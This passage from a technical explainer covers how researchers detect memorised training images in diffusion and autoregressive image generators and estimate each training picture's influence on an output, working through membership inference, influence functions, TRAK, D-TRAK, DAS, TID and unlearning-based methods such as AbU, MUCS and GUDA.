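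Captions also affect memorisation. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, 2023) reports that duplicated images contribute to memorisation when their captions are duplicated too. In the cases examined, duplicating the images alone did not increase memorisation and sometimes reduced it. A plausible reason is that a repeated caption teaches the model to associate one set of words with one picture. If twenty websites post the Northumberland photograph with the alt-text "Bedlington terrier on a beach", the model is more likely to memorise it than if each site writes its own description.

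### Newer and larger models

Developers now have good reason to remove duplicates before training. Aubin and colleagues removed nearly 27 million while building MONET. This should reduce copying but may not end it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", which reproduce a training image largely intact but vary part of it. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates. Template verbatims are harder to detect than exact copies because the examiner has to find the original and mask the part that varies.

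Results for later models are less complete than those for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* tested Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, on 500 prompts known to cause copying, and only 39 gave a similarity above even 0.3. This doesn't establish that Stable Diffusion 3 copies much less, because earlier researchers found those prompts by testing earlier models, and it may have memorised other pictures that nobody has tried to prompt for. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten pictures that version 6 of Midjourney appears to have memorised. This is evidence that a later commercial model could copy, but it doesn't measure how often.

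Some newer generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) recovered 698 training images from such models, so copying still occurs in generators newer than the first version of Stable Diffusion.

### When the dataset is closed

If the developer keeps the training set secret, an examiner cannot search it, but can use membership inference to try to work out from the model's behaviour whether a particular picture was in the set. In the simplest version, the examiner adds noise to the picture and has the model estimate that noise. Training reduces the model's errors on the pictures it uses, so an unusually small error suggests that the picture was among them. The examiner needs to add a moderate amount of noise, because too little makes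 the task easy for any picture and too much makes it impossible.

Some pictures produce small errors even if the model never trained on them, since a blank wall is easier to clean up than a crowd. Nasr and colleagues therefore trained 16 models, each on a random half of a collection of tiny images, so that they could compare the errors of models that had seen a picture with those of models that had not. They caught 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaging the errors over several samples of noise and over mirror images of each picture raised the share caught from 7% to 44%. On sets of faces and medical images, *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports catching 100% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but detection became harder as the training set grew.

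Only a large company can train 16 copies of a large commercial generator, and the results on big models are much worse. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 using only its outputs and scored 66%. Given one training image and one image from outside the training data, the test ranks them correctly about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

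*DIME* (2026) explains that, for a claim about one photograph, the relevant figure is the share of training images the test catches when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of other images. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* reports 6.38% for diffusion models and 94.57% for autoregressive ones. Suppose a photographer tests 10,000 pictures, 100 of which were used to train a diffusion model. The test would catch about six of the 100 and miss the rest. It would also wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so about 94% of the pictures it flagged would be false positives.

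Some published scores are probably too high. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) took its training images from LAION and its non-training images from COCO, a separate research collection. A program could score well by telling the two collections apart, without detecting whether an image was used in training. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing both groups from the same source, but it tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 after further training on 416 to 2,500 pictures. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (October 2026) also uses small models and further-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such results may be relevant to adapters, which also involve further training on a few pictures, but they are poor evidence about a base model trained on billions. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference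 Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) had already reported that these attacks fail under realistic test conditions.

An artist with a large portfolio has a better chance, because weak signals from many pictures add up. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* reports that it takes about 200 pictures to detect that a diffusion model trained on a set. The result is evidence about the set as a whole and doesn't show whether any single picture was used. Outsiders also cannot measure how often the test is wrong for a closed commercial model, because they don't know which pictures it was trained on.

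### What a match proves, and what a failed search leaves open

Suppose the output matches the woman's photograph pebble for pebble, the photograph was online before the developer collected the data, and the copy recurs when the investigator reruns the prompt with new seeds. The only reasonable explanation is that the developer trained the model on her photograph or on another copy of it. Rerunning the prompt shows that the model can produce the picture without anyone uploading it.

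The match does not show whether the developer used her own copy or one that another site took from her blog. It also does not settle whether anyone broke the law, which is for the courts to decide. Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 175-million-image experiment, worries in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that lawyers cite this work as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not. Carlini wrote those papers to study privacy and security.

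A failed search proves much less. Even if every link still works, the investigator may have searched only part of the training set, or the detector may have missed a heavily cropped copy.

A looser kind of search can find resemblances that fall short of copying. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to list each picture's attributes, such as a garment's shape, material and pattern, and ranks training images by how many they share with the output. A list of shared attributes is easier for a layperson to understand than a cosine similarity. But shared attributes don't show that a training image influenced the output, since any two pictures of grey, woolly dogs will have some in common.

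Even a perfect search of the complete training set would find only pictures that look like the output. The model learned what a Bedlington terrier looks like from photographs of Bedlingtons in kitchens, in gardens and at dog shows. A search for copies of the generated picture of a Bedlington on a beach would miss these photographs, even though the model might have drawn another breed, such as a poodle, without them.

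## Estimating influence from the model's gradients

The most direct way to find the kitchen photographs that helped the model draw a Bedlington is to repeat Dai and Gifford's test for every picture in turn, removing the picture and retraining the model. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining.

Nobody can do this for a web-scale dataset. Ranking every picture in LAION-5B would take 5.85 billion training runs. Even if each run took only a minute, much faster than real training, doing them one after another would take about 11,000 years. Some methods retrain on random subsets of the data instead, but they still need to train thousands or tens of thousands of models, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues explain in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023).

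The main family of attribution methods works from the finished model, without retraining it. These methods estimate how the model's weights would change if a given picture were removed from the training data, and how that change would affect the output. The only math needed to follow them is the idea of a slope.

### A model with one weight

For example, a model might have a single weight and learn from the numbers 2, 4 and 9. For each number, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is the squared distance between the number and the weight. The total loss is smallest when the weight is the mean, 5. Without the 9, the best weight is 3, so the true effect of removing 9 is to change the weight by −2.

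Now suppose that retraining is too expensive, and all we have is the finished weight. The slope of a number's loss tells us how fast that loss rises as the weight increases:

slope = 2 × (weight − number)

At a weight of 5, the slopes are 6 for the number 2, 2 for the number 4, and −8 for the number 9. They add up to zero, which is why training stopped there. Without the 9, the remaining slopes add up to 8, so lowering the weight would reduce the loss. How far the weight falls depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Each number's slope changes by 2 for every unit the weight moves, so the three together change by 6. That gives an estimate:

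shift ≈ slope of the removed example ÷ total curvature = −8 ÷ 6 = −1.33

This is an influence function. Its estimate has the right sign but is a third too small, because it divides by the curvature of all three numbers, including the removed 9. Dividing by the curvature of the two remaining numbers, which is 4, gives exactly −8 ÷ 4 = −2.

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, derive the general formula by gradually reducing how much an example counts instead of deleting it at once. If the 9 counts as half an example, the mean is 10.5 ÷ 2.5 = 4.2, a shift of −0.8. The influence function predicts half of −1.33, or −0.67. The mean moves faster as the 9 counts for less, but the influence function measures only the initial rate and assumes that it stays the same. Mathematicians call this straight-line estimate first-order.

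### Unusual examples and groups

The same calculation for the 4 gives a shift of +0.33, while the true shift is +0.5. Both estimates are two thirds of the true value, so they rank the examples correctly. But the error for the 9 is four times as large, because the 9 is further from the rest.

In models with more weights, the estimate can also fall short by a different proportion for each example. Statisticians call the relevant quantity leverage. Roughly, it is the share of the curvature that the example itself supplies, where that example matters. Each of our three numbers has a leverage of one third, and a simple correction recovers the true answer:

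corrected shift = estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) = −1.33 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = −2

One beach photograph among millions has a leverage close to zero, so the correction hardly matters. But if the woman's photograph is the only one of a Bedlington in the dataset, few other pictures constrain the relevant weights. Its leverage could then be close to 1, and the uncorrected estimate could be far too small. This is a problem because a lone photograph of a rare subject is also the kind most likely to have a large effect.

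Adding up the estimates for single examples can also misjudge the effect of removing a group. Removing both the 4 and the 9 moves the mean from 5 to 2, a shift of −3, but the two separate estimates add up to only −1. Attribution methods usually add up the scores of single pictures to predict the effect of removing many, and *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limitations of its own method. A developer who wants to know what would happen without any Bedlingtons therefore can't rely on the sum.

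### Millions of weights

In a neural network, every weight has its own slope, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. The curvature becomes a table with an entry for each pair of weights, because changing one weight can alter the slope for another. The output has a gradient too, which describes how it would respond to a small change in each weight. Putting these together gives the general influence function:

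influence ≈ gradient of the output × inverse curvature × gradient of the training example

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example's gradient gives the direction in which the weights would move if the example were removed. The inverse curvature determines how far they would move, which is farther where the loss is nearly flat and less far where it curves sharply. The output's gradient converts this movement into a change in the output. The full formula also divides by the number of training examples, which doesn't affect the ranking.

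The curvature table is the main obstacle. One model that Zheng and colleagues tested makes images of only 32 by 32 pixels but has 35.7 million weights. Its table would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries and take up some 5 petabytes, and the formula requires inverting the table.

The simplest solution is to leave out the curvature and multiply the two gradients together. A training image then gets a high score if adjusting the weights to fit it would also fit the output. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats all the weights as equally informative. Most newer methods keep the curvature but approximate it. Li and colleagues point out that these methods also assume training reached the exact minimum of the loss, when in practice it stops nearby.

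### What diffusion models add

A diffusion model outputs an image, which consists of thousands of numbers, but the influence function needs a single number whose gradient (slope) it can take. The natural choice is the probability that the model generates this image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that this probability is difficult to compute and its gradient even harder, so researchers use a substitute. This is usually the denoising loss, the error that the network learns to reduce in training, measured on the generated image.

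That loss is an average over 1,000 noise levels and unlimited noise patterns. Computing the gradient for one level and one pattern takes a run forward and back through the network. Researchers save time by sampling perhaps 10 or 100 levels, but 100 levels for each of 50,000 training pictures still means 5 million runs.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a way of compressing gradients that several later methods adopted. It multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which makes each number in the shorter result a random mixture of all the slopes. If two gradients point in similar directions, their compressed versions usually do too. Zheng and colleagues shrink 35.7 million slopes to 32,768 numbers this way. The curvature table then has about a billion entries and takes up roughly 4 gigabytes, which is small enough for a computer to invert. TRAK estimates this table from products of the compressed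 gradients, and assumes that the network's output changes in proportion to any change in the weights.

For image classifiers, TRAK differentiates a measure of the model's confidence in the correct label. Diffusion models have no correct label, so versions of TRAK for these models usually differentiate the denoising loss. Most of the computation goes into the training gradients, which the program calculates once and stores. After that, each new output requires only its own gradients and a multiplication. For a model with 300 million weights and gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers, the random table would take up more than a terabyte, so TRAK's software generates it in blocks as needed.

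Compressing the gradients too much can hide the training images that matter. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically, for simplified models, that the score linking an example to itself shrinks in proportion to the compression, while the scores of unrelated examples shrink only by about the square root of that. If the program keeps one number in a hundred, the first score falls about a hundredfold and the others only about tenfold, so with enough compression they become indistinguishable. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on small image models stopped improving noticeably once the compressed gradients were long enough, and settled on 32,768 numbers per gradient. This suggests that compression can work for models of this size, though larger ones may need longer gradients.

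### Following the image as it forms

Georgiev and colleagues apply TRAK to each step of generation separately. At a given step, they use the network to make a one-step guess at the finished image, which looks like a blurred average of the images that could still emerge. They add that step's amount of noise to the guess and differentiate the network's error in estimating the noise. For the training images, they differentiate the ordinary loss, averaged over random noise levels.

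Georgiev and colleagues tried this on an image of a horse from a small model. To find out when the horse appeared, they restarted generation many times from each intermediate picture and used a classifier to count how many of the results showed a horse. The share rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. At about step 575, horses began to appear among the training pictures with the strongest positive influence on the image. After about step 500, the pictures with the strongest negative influence were horses too. The researchers suggest that the image was certain to show a horse by then, so only other horse pictures, such as ones of a different colour, could still change it.

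For the terrier on the beach, this could separate the training photographs that influenced the dog from those that influenced the sand, provided the two formed at different steps. If they formed together, the researchers' other technique might help. It differentiates only the error inside a chosen region of the image, such as the dog.

Scoring a single generation step takes only one forward and backward pass through the network, but Georgiev and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 trained models for one dataset and 50 for another. An outsider would probably have access to one at most. The scores also describe individual steps, so they don't directly show what caused the finished image.

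### The wrong quantity that worked better

Zheng and colleagues first applied TRAK to finished images as the theory recommends, by differentiating the denoising loss. To test the attribution scores, they trained models on random subsets of the data and measured how well the scores predicted the order of those models' losses on a given image. On this measure, perfect predictions would get 100% and random ones about 0%.

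They then discovered by accident that they got better scores by differentiating the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, ignoring the noise that the program actually added. It is not obvious why this method, D-TRAK, helps, since models aren't trained to make their predictions small and the test was about the denoising loss. But for generated images of cars and horses, with gradients at 100 noise levels, D-TRAK scored 22.6% and TRAK 12.1%. Differentiating the plain average of the predicted noise scored 20.8%, while using the loss with the weights that probability theory prescribes scored only 3.8%. D-TRAK also needs less computation, since it did better with 10 noise levels than TRAK did with 100.

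A comparison of the two gradients gives a clue:

gradient of the denoising loss = 2 × (predicted noise − added noise) × gradient of the prediction

gradient of D-TRAK's quantity = 2 × predicted noise × gradient of the prediction

Zheng and colleagues suspected that D-TRAK preserves more of the last term, the gradient of the prediction. They tested mixtures of the predicted and added noise in different proportions. The proportions used in the denoising loss scored worst, and scores improved as the mixture moved away from them in either direction, including when it left out the predicted noise entirely. In a well-trained model, the predicted and added noise nearly cancel. What remains may be mostly unpredictable error, and multiplying the gradient by it would scramble the useful information. This reading of the experiment seems plausible, but Zheng and colleagues said they had no satisfactory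 theoretical explanation.

Lin and colleagues offered an explanation for why D-TRAK works a year later. The denoising loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the truth. Two models can be equally far from the truth in different directions, so their losses can match even when their images differ. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat, and someone retrains it without the cats. From the same seed, it may now generate a dog with much the same loss. D-TRAK doesn't compare the prediction with the truth, and they believe this is why it works.

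To test this, they generated 60 images, removed 1,000 random training pictures before each retraining, and generated the images again. The change in the pixels correlated more strongly with the change in the predicted noise (0.485) than with the change in the loss (0.257). In one pair of images, the loss differed by only 0.0007, although the images were among the most different in the experiment.

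This is good evidence that the loss is a poor measure of changes in an image. It doesn't fully explain D-TRAK's success, though, because Zheng and colleagues tested how well the methods predicted the loss. Lin and colleagues argue in an appendix that changes in the loss and changes in the predicted noise should rank retrained models the same way. That is hard to accept, because the two measures tracked the images so differently in their own experiment.

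Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that some of D-TRAK's advantage may come from accidentally repairing a poor estimate of the curvature. TRAK and D-TRAK build their curvature tables from the same gradients that they use for the scores, so changing the quantity being differentiated also changes the table. A table built from the network's predictions alone doesn't depend on the added noise, so swapping out the noise wouldn't change it. They also complain that D-TRAK's designers chose the new quantity because it did well on the benchmark.

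### The Diffusion Attribution Score

Lin and colleagues' own method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), starts from the comparison that they think matters. It estimates the squared difference between the noise that the original model predicts and the noise that a model retrained without the picture would predict. The quantity to differentiate is therefore the prediction itself. (A later paper by Liu and colleagues classes DAS with the methods that differentiate the denoising loss, which doesn't match this derivation.)

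DAS avoids the retraining by assuming that the prediction changes linearly with the weights. It then estimates the new weights with one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a curve from its slope and curvature. The result includes two corrections for each training picture. One is the residual, which is the model's remaining error on that picture. The other divides by 1 − leverage, as in the example with three numbers.

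DAS beat D-TRAK in Lin and colleagues' tests, but the full calculation takes a great deal of computation. They reduce this by compressing the gradients, sampling fewer noise levels, or using only part of the network. They also tried computing scores only for the 1,000 training pictures most similar to the output according to CLIP, and setting the other scores to zero. For generated images, this lowered the benchmark score from 29.6% to 23.3%, barely above D-TRAK's 22.6%. Like a similarity search, the shortlist can miss influential pictures that don't resemble the output. It would probably leave out the photograph of the foggy harbour from the earlier example, which had no dog and no beach.

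### Better estimates of the curvature

Mlodozeniec and colleagues still differentiate the denoising loss but improve the estimate of the curvature. Their approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the large table with two small ones. One describes the numbers entering the layer, and the other how the loss responds to the numbers leaving it. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (a Kronecker product) approximates the large table.

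A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its full table would have 348 billion entries, while the two small tables have 1.2 million in total. The program can invert the small tables separately and doesn't need random compression to make the curvature manageable, but it still has to compute a gradient for every training picture.

K-FAC is also less sensitive to damping, a small number added to the curvature. Without damping, the inverse curvature is huge in directions where the loss is almost flat, and a tiny error there can dominate the score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and D-TRAK often fail completely if the damping is too small. Finding the best value requires training many models for comparison, which is the kind of retraining these methods are meant to avoid. With K-FAC, almost any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well.

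Some of their other results are less encouraging. When they tried to predict changes in a standard lower bound on an image's probability, differentiating the ordinary loss worked better than differentiating the bound. Gradients at high noise levels sometimes predicted changes at low noise levels better than gradients at the low levels did. The influence functions also predicted that removing pictures would often reduce the loss on a generated image, but removal nearly always increased it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the method can find important pictures but can't reliably predict how much the output would change. They single out copyright infringement as a case that needs more accuracy.

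Li and colleagues suggest that some parts of a network are more informative than others. They trained Stable Diffusion further on 600 pictures, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, and then had it generate images that combined them. Gradients from some parts of the network were best at finding the pictures with the same subject, while other parts did better for style or background. Their method learns how much to rely on each part from the top of an existing method's ranking, so it could reinforce that method's mistakes. The experiment also assumes that the pictures with a matching subject are the ones that influenced the generated image, which is likely here but wasn't tested by removing those pictures from the training data.

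### Measuring the denoising direction

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method called TID. At every step of generation, a diffusion model in effect gives a direction in which to change the noisy picture so that it looks more like a real one. TID takes noisy versions of the generated image and estimates how much that direction would change if the model had been trained without a particular picture. TID's definition also covers flow matching and other variants, but Liu and colleagues tested only one type of model.

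In practice, TID differentiates the sum of all the numbers in the network's output. This takes little compute, but the sum is a crude summary because an increase in one pixel can cancel a decrease in another. TID uses Kronecker factors for the curvature. The final score is a square, so it is never negative, and we can't tell from a high score whether a picture pushed the output towards its final form or away from it.

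Liu and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time to see which mattered. For each version, they took the top 2% of training pictures for each of 20 generated images, removed them all, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same noise. The score measures how reliably this changes the images more than removing random pictures does. A score of 0.5 means no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

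| Version of TID | Score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.835 |
| Differentiates the denoising loss | 0.757 |
| Differentiates D-TRAK's quantity | 0.814 |
| Uses different noise for each picture | 0.758 |
| Keeps the size of each gradient | 0.783 |
| Adds the residual | 0.832 |
| Adds the residual and leverage | 0.838 |
| Uses the kind of curvature table that Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer | 0.792 |

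The choice of noise mattered about as much as the choice of quantity. TID adds exactly the same noise to the generated image and to every training picture before comparing their gradients, because different noise can by itself make two gradients differ.

Normalising the gradients, which means scaling them all to the same size, also helped. Otherwise, pictures that are difficult for the model and noise levels with large gradients can dominate the ranking. But in the original formula, a large gradient means that a picture would move the weights further. TID discards that information, so its scores are useful for ranking pictures but not for measuring how much influence each one had or for dividing royalties on that basis. Liu and colleagues also warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

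The residual and leverage corrections made almost no difference. The changes of 0.003 are far smaller than the main result's standard error of 0.027 over six runs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that TRAK's developers had also dropped the corresponding terms without losing accuracy. The three numbers show how this can happen, since they all had the same leverage and the correction therefore changed the size of each estimate but not their order.

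However, this experiment isn't a good test of the correction for unusual pictures. Removing the top 2% for each of the 20 images took out about 15,400 of the 50,000 training pictures, so an error in the score of one rare photograph would hardly show up. Leverage may still matter for a claim about a single picture.

Liu and colleagues conclude that terms required by an exact derivation did not improve the rankings. The curvature result supports them, since the table with the better theoretical justification did worse. Zheng and colleagues' accidental finding therefore looks less like a fluke. The derivations assume a model that has finished training and responds linearly to changes. Real networks do neither, so a term that is correct under those assumptions can add more error than it removes.

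### Large and small training sets

DAS does more of its computation in advance than TID. On CIFAR-10, DAS took 18 hours on one H100 processor to prepare its stored gradients, and could then attribute a new image in a fraction of a second. TID took only 1.7 hours to prepare its curvature tables, but storing its training gradients would take about a petabyte, so it has to compute them again for each batch of images. With 32 noise levels, each batch requires 1.6 million runs through the network and back. Liu and colleagues built a much faster model, TIDE, that imitates TID's rankings.

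None of this comes close to the scale of LAION-5B. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, DAS needed about 23 milliseconds per picture at each noise level. At that speed, processing 5.85 billion pictures at 32 noise levels would take one processor nearly 140 years, or a thousand processors about seven weeks. It would take longer for a commercial generator, which has a larger network and uses larger images.

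There may also be little influence for the methods to detect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed that when the training set is large enough, removing a random half of it hardly changes the probability of a generated image, because the other half contains similar pictures that have much the same effect on the model. If a model can do without half of its training data, the influence of one ordinary photograph must be tiny, and the approximations' errors could easily be larger. Removing a well-chosen group can have a clearer effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, deleting a random third of the training pictures left the generated images almost unchanged, while deleting a slightly smaller set chosen by TID visibly altered them.

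Adapters are more manageable. Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested their methods on Stable Diffusion adapters trained on thousands of paintings, and needed gradients only for the adapter's 25.5 million weights. The scores compare the adapter's training pictures with one another and don't cover the base model's training data. An investigator who recovers an adapter and the twenty photographs of a dog it was trained on could use the same methods. But with so few photographs, it would be simpler to retrain the adapter twenty times, leaving out a different photograph each time.

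## Estimating influence by unlearning and by cheaper methods

Retraining a large model even once is hard, unlike retraining an adapter twenty times. A possible substitute is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on something. To find the photographs that helped a model draw the woolly dog on the beach, a developer could make it unlearn each training picture in turn and check how well it can still draw the dog. For a web-scale dataset, that would again take billions of runs.

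Researchers avoid this by making the model forget the generated image, then checking which training pictures it has become worse at removing noise from. If it has become worse with the photograph of the Bedlington under the kitchen table, but not with a picture of a lorry, the kitchen photograph probably helped it generate the dog. This method needs only one round of unlearning for each generated image.

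### Why the reversed question can work

The earlier model with one weight learned from the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and settled on a weight of 5. To find which of the three matters most to its loss on the number 8, we unlearn the 8. The slope of that loss is −6 and the total curvature is 6, so one unlearning step moves the weight by −6 ÷ 6 = −1. At the new weight of 4, the loss on the 9 has risen from 16 to 25, while the loss on the 4 has fallen from 1 to 0 and the loss on the 2 from 9 to 4. Ranked from the largest increase in loss to the largest decrease, the order is 9, 4, 2.

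Retraining gives the same order. Removing the 9 raises the loss on the 8 by 16, removing the 4 lowers it by 2.75, and removing the 2 lowers it by 6.75.

The orders agree because the straight-line estimate is the same in both directions:

estimated change = slope of the output's loss × slope of the training example's loss ÷ curvature

For the 9, this gives (−6 × −8) ÷ 6 = 8, whether we forget the 8 and look at the 9 or remove the 9 and look at the 8. In a real network the straight line is an approximation, so the reversed method assumes that influence is roughly symmetric. Serrà and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, acknowledge that their method does not establish that a training picture caused the output. They rely on earlier experiments in which the effects in the two directions were correlated.

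The assumption could fail when the training set contains duplicates. If there are 100 copies of a photograph, unlearning a similar image should raise the loss on all of them, so every copy will get a high score, even though removing any one copy might change nothing.

### Forgetting one image and little else

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, developed a version that later papers call AbU, for "attribution by unlearning". The obvious way to make a model forget an image is to adjust its weights so that its loss on the image rises. But this also ruins the model's ability to draw unrelated things. AbU therefore minimises a quantity with two parts:

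−(loss on the generated image) + penalty for moving weights that matter to the training data

The penalty uses the Fisher information, which here estimates how quickly the loss on the training data would rise if a weight changed. Weights with high Fisher information hardly change. The full Fisher information has an entry for every pair of weights, so Wang and colleagues keep only one number per weight. They adjust only some of the weights in cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words to regions of the picture, and sometimes a single update step is enough.

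The program then computes the loss on every training picture before and after the unlearning, at 10 or 20 of the 1,000 noise levels, and scores each picture by the increase. Without the penalty, removing the top-ranked pictures and retraining had no more effect than removing random ones. Wang and colleagues also tried D-TRAK's change to the loss, which had greatly helped gradient methods, but found no similar gain.

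Serrà and colleagues' method, MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew), protects the model's other abilities by continuing to train it on real training pictures. First, the program measures how badly an untrained copy of the network does, with random weights. This is the null loss. It then copies the trained model and minimises:

average loss on training pictures − 0.2 × average capped loss on the generated image

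"Capped" means any loss above the null loss counts as equal to it. Without the cap, the program could keep improving the total by making the model worse at the generated image than a network that had learned nothing, which would probably damage much else. Unlearning stops when the capped loss reaches 95% of the null loss, so images that are harder to unlearn get more steps. The average was 109 steps on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

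MUCS then scores each training picture by how much its loss has changed relative to its size:

score = average of (loss after − loss before) ÷ (loss after + loss before)

A picture whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while one whose loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Plain subtraction would give both pictures 0.1, even though the first one's loss has doubled.

The program takes this average over 100 combinations of noise level and noise pattern, and uses the same 100 for every picture and both models. Otherwise, as with TID, differences in the noise could hide the small change that unlearning causes. Reusing the same combinations mattered more than any other design choice that Serrà and colleagues tested.

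MUCS uses the noise levels from the steps the model takes to generate an image, but leaves out the last 30%, which affect only small details and textures. The score therefore depends mainly on layout, objects and colour. That suits tracing where the dog came from, but MUCS might miss a photograph that contributed only the texture of its coat.

When Serrà and colleagues ran AbU on their own models, it did little better than random selection, although it had been among the best methods in its developers' tests. On a collection of paintings, about 40% of AbU's top pictures for one output were also among its top pictures for another, compared with 3% for MUCS and 2% expected by chance. A method that keeps returning the same pictures may be finding those that any disturbance to the model would affect.

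### Removing a whole group

Complaints about image generators often concern a whole source or category of pictures. An illustrator may object to the use of her entire portfolio, and a developer may need to decide whether to exclude a website or every picture tagged as sexual. Ranking pictures individually isn't enough for these cases, because the effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each picture alone.

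In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) unlearn a group of training images and then check the generated image. This measures the group's influence on the generated image directly rather than in reverse, so the method does not need influence to be symmetric. Unlearning each group is feasible because a dataset has far fewer groups than images.

GUDA trains the new model to make the same noise estimates as the old one for the remaining pictures, to preserve what the model has learned about them. To unlearn the group, it redirects the model towards other pictures. Suppose the group is all Bedlingtons. GUDA adds noise to a Bedlington and works out which remaining pictures could have produced the same noisy picture, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then trains the model to estimate the noise as if the noisy picture had come from one of those. The model might then produce a poodle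 where it would once have produced a Bedlington.

Prompts make this harder. A model that had never trained on an art style would not have trained on captions describing it either, so it is not obvious how it should respond to them. Murata and colleagues rewrite each caption, keeping the subject but replacing the description of the style with a description of another, usually similar, style. For example, "dynamic forms" might become "soft shading". They then train the model to respond to the original caption as it responded to the rewritten one before unlearning.

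The influence of a group is the difference between two estimates of how probable the generated image is:

influence of the group = estimate from the full model − estimate from the model without the group

Each estimate is a lower bound on the log probability. A positive difference suggests that the group contributed to the image. The developer can reuse the unlearned models for every later output.

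Murata and colleagues compared GUDA with actual retraining on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For 2,048 generated images, GUDA took about two hours and retraining took 208. Both methods identified the same class as most influential for 73% of the images. DAS took 35 hours, but it matched retraining for 72% of the images when the researchers combined its scores by class, so this test gives less support to their argument against adding up single scores.

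They also tested art styles, using a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on 60 styles. Among the 16 styles they scored, GUDA picked the same top style as retraining for 46% of images, compared with 34% for CLIP similarity and 5% for AbU. Guessing would give about 6%. The comparison models all started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, whose original data may have included similar art, so the experiment measures the influence of the further training, not of everything the model had learned about a style.

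Someone has to sort the training pictures into groups before using GUDA, and the current version does not allow the groups to overlap. GUDA also needs the pictures themselves, so a developer who has deleted CSAM, and may not lawfully possess it, can't use the method to measure what that material contributed. MUCS and AbU have the same limitation because they can score only pictures they can still load.

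### Attributing one part of an image

Sometimes only part of an image is harmful. For example, a generated advertisement might show a real woman's face in front of a beach. Her complaint is about the face, but the beach covers more of the image, so beach photographs may dominate a ranking of training images by their influence on the whole image.

Unlearning can target one region of an image. Wang and colleagues took a generated image of a motorcycle and a stop sign, used an object detector to draw a box around each, and made the model forget only the pixels inside one box at a time. The method traced the two boxes to different training pictures. In the advertisement, an investigator could draw the box around the face.

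A box doesn't help with style, which affects the whole image. The method of Li and colleagues is better suited to style because it learns how much to rely on each part of the network. In their experiment, gradients from earlier layers tended to be best for style, and those from certain attention components for backgrounds. The method can learn separate settings for each kind of element. It applies them only to the generated image's gradients, so the program can switch from subject to style without recomputing anything for the training pictures.

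Neither approach helps much when the harm comes from combining different kinds of content. If an image puts a child's face on a sexualised adult body, one search may lead to family photographs and the other to lawful adult pictures. Both results could be correct without explaining why the model was able to combine the two. To investigate that, a developer would do better to test the effect of removing a whole category of images from the training data.

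### Training a fast search to imitate a slow method

AbU is too slow to run on every image a commercial service produces. Generating an image took 21.5 seconds, but attributing it across about 100,000 training pictures took 2.28 hours, nearly all of it spent measuring the loss on each picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, point out that such services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image, so attributing an image could cost far more than the service charges for it.

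Their solution is distillation, training a fast program to imitate a slow one. They generated 5,000 images and used an ordinary similarity search to select 10,000 training pictures for each. They ranked these pictures with an improved version of AbU, which gave 50 million examples. They then trained a small network to convert standard image and text embeddings into new ones, in which highly ranked pictures lie close to the generated image. One training example in ten was a random picture from outside the selection, labelled as least influential to teach the network to reject irrelevant pictures too.

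After that, attribution is a similarity search, which took 19 milliseconds and 354 megabytes of storage. D-TRAK took 47 seconds and 30 gigabytes, more than the 19 gigabytes of training pictures. The search uses only embeddings, so a developer could let outsiders run it without giving them the model's weights.

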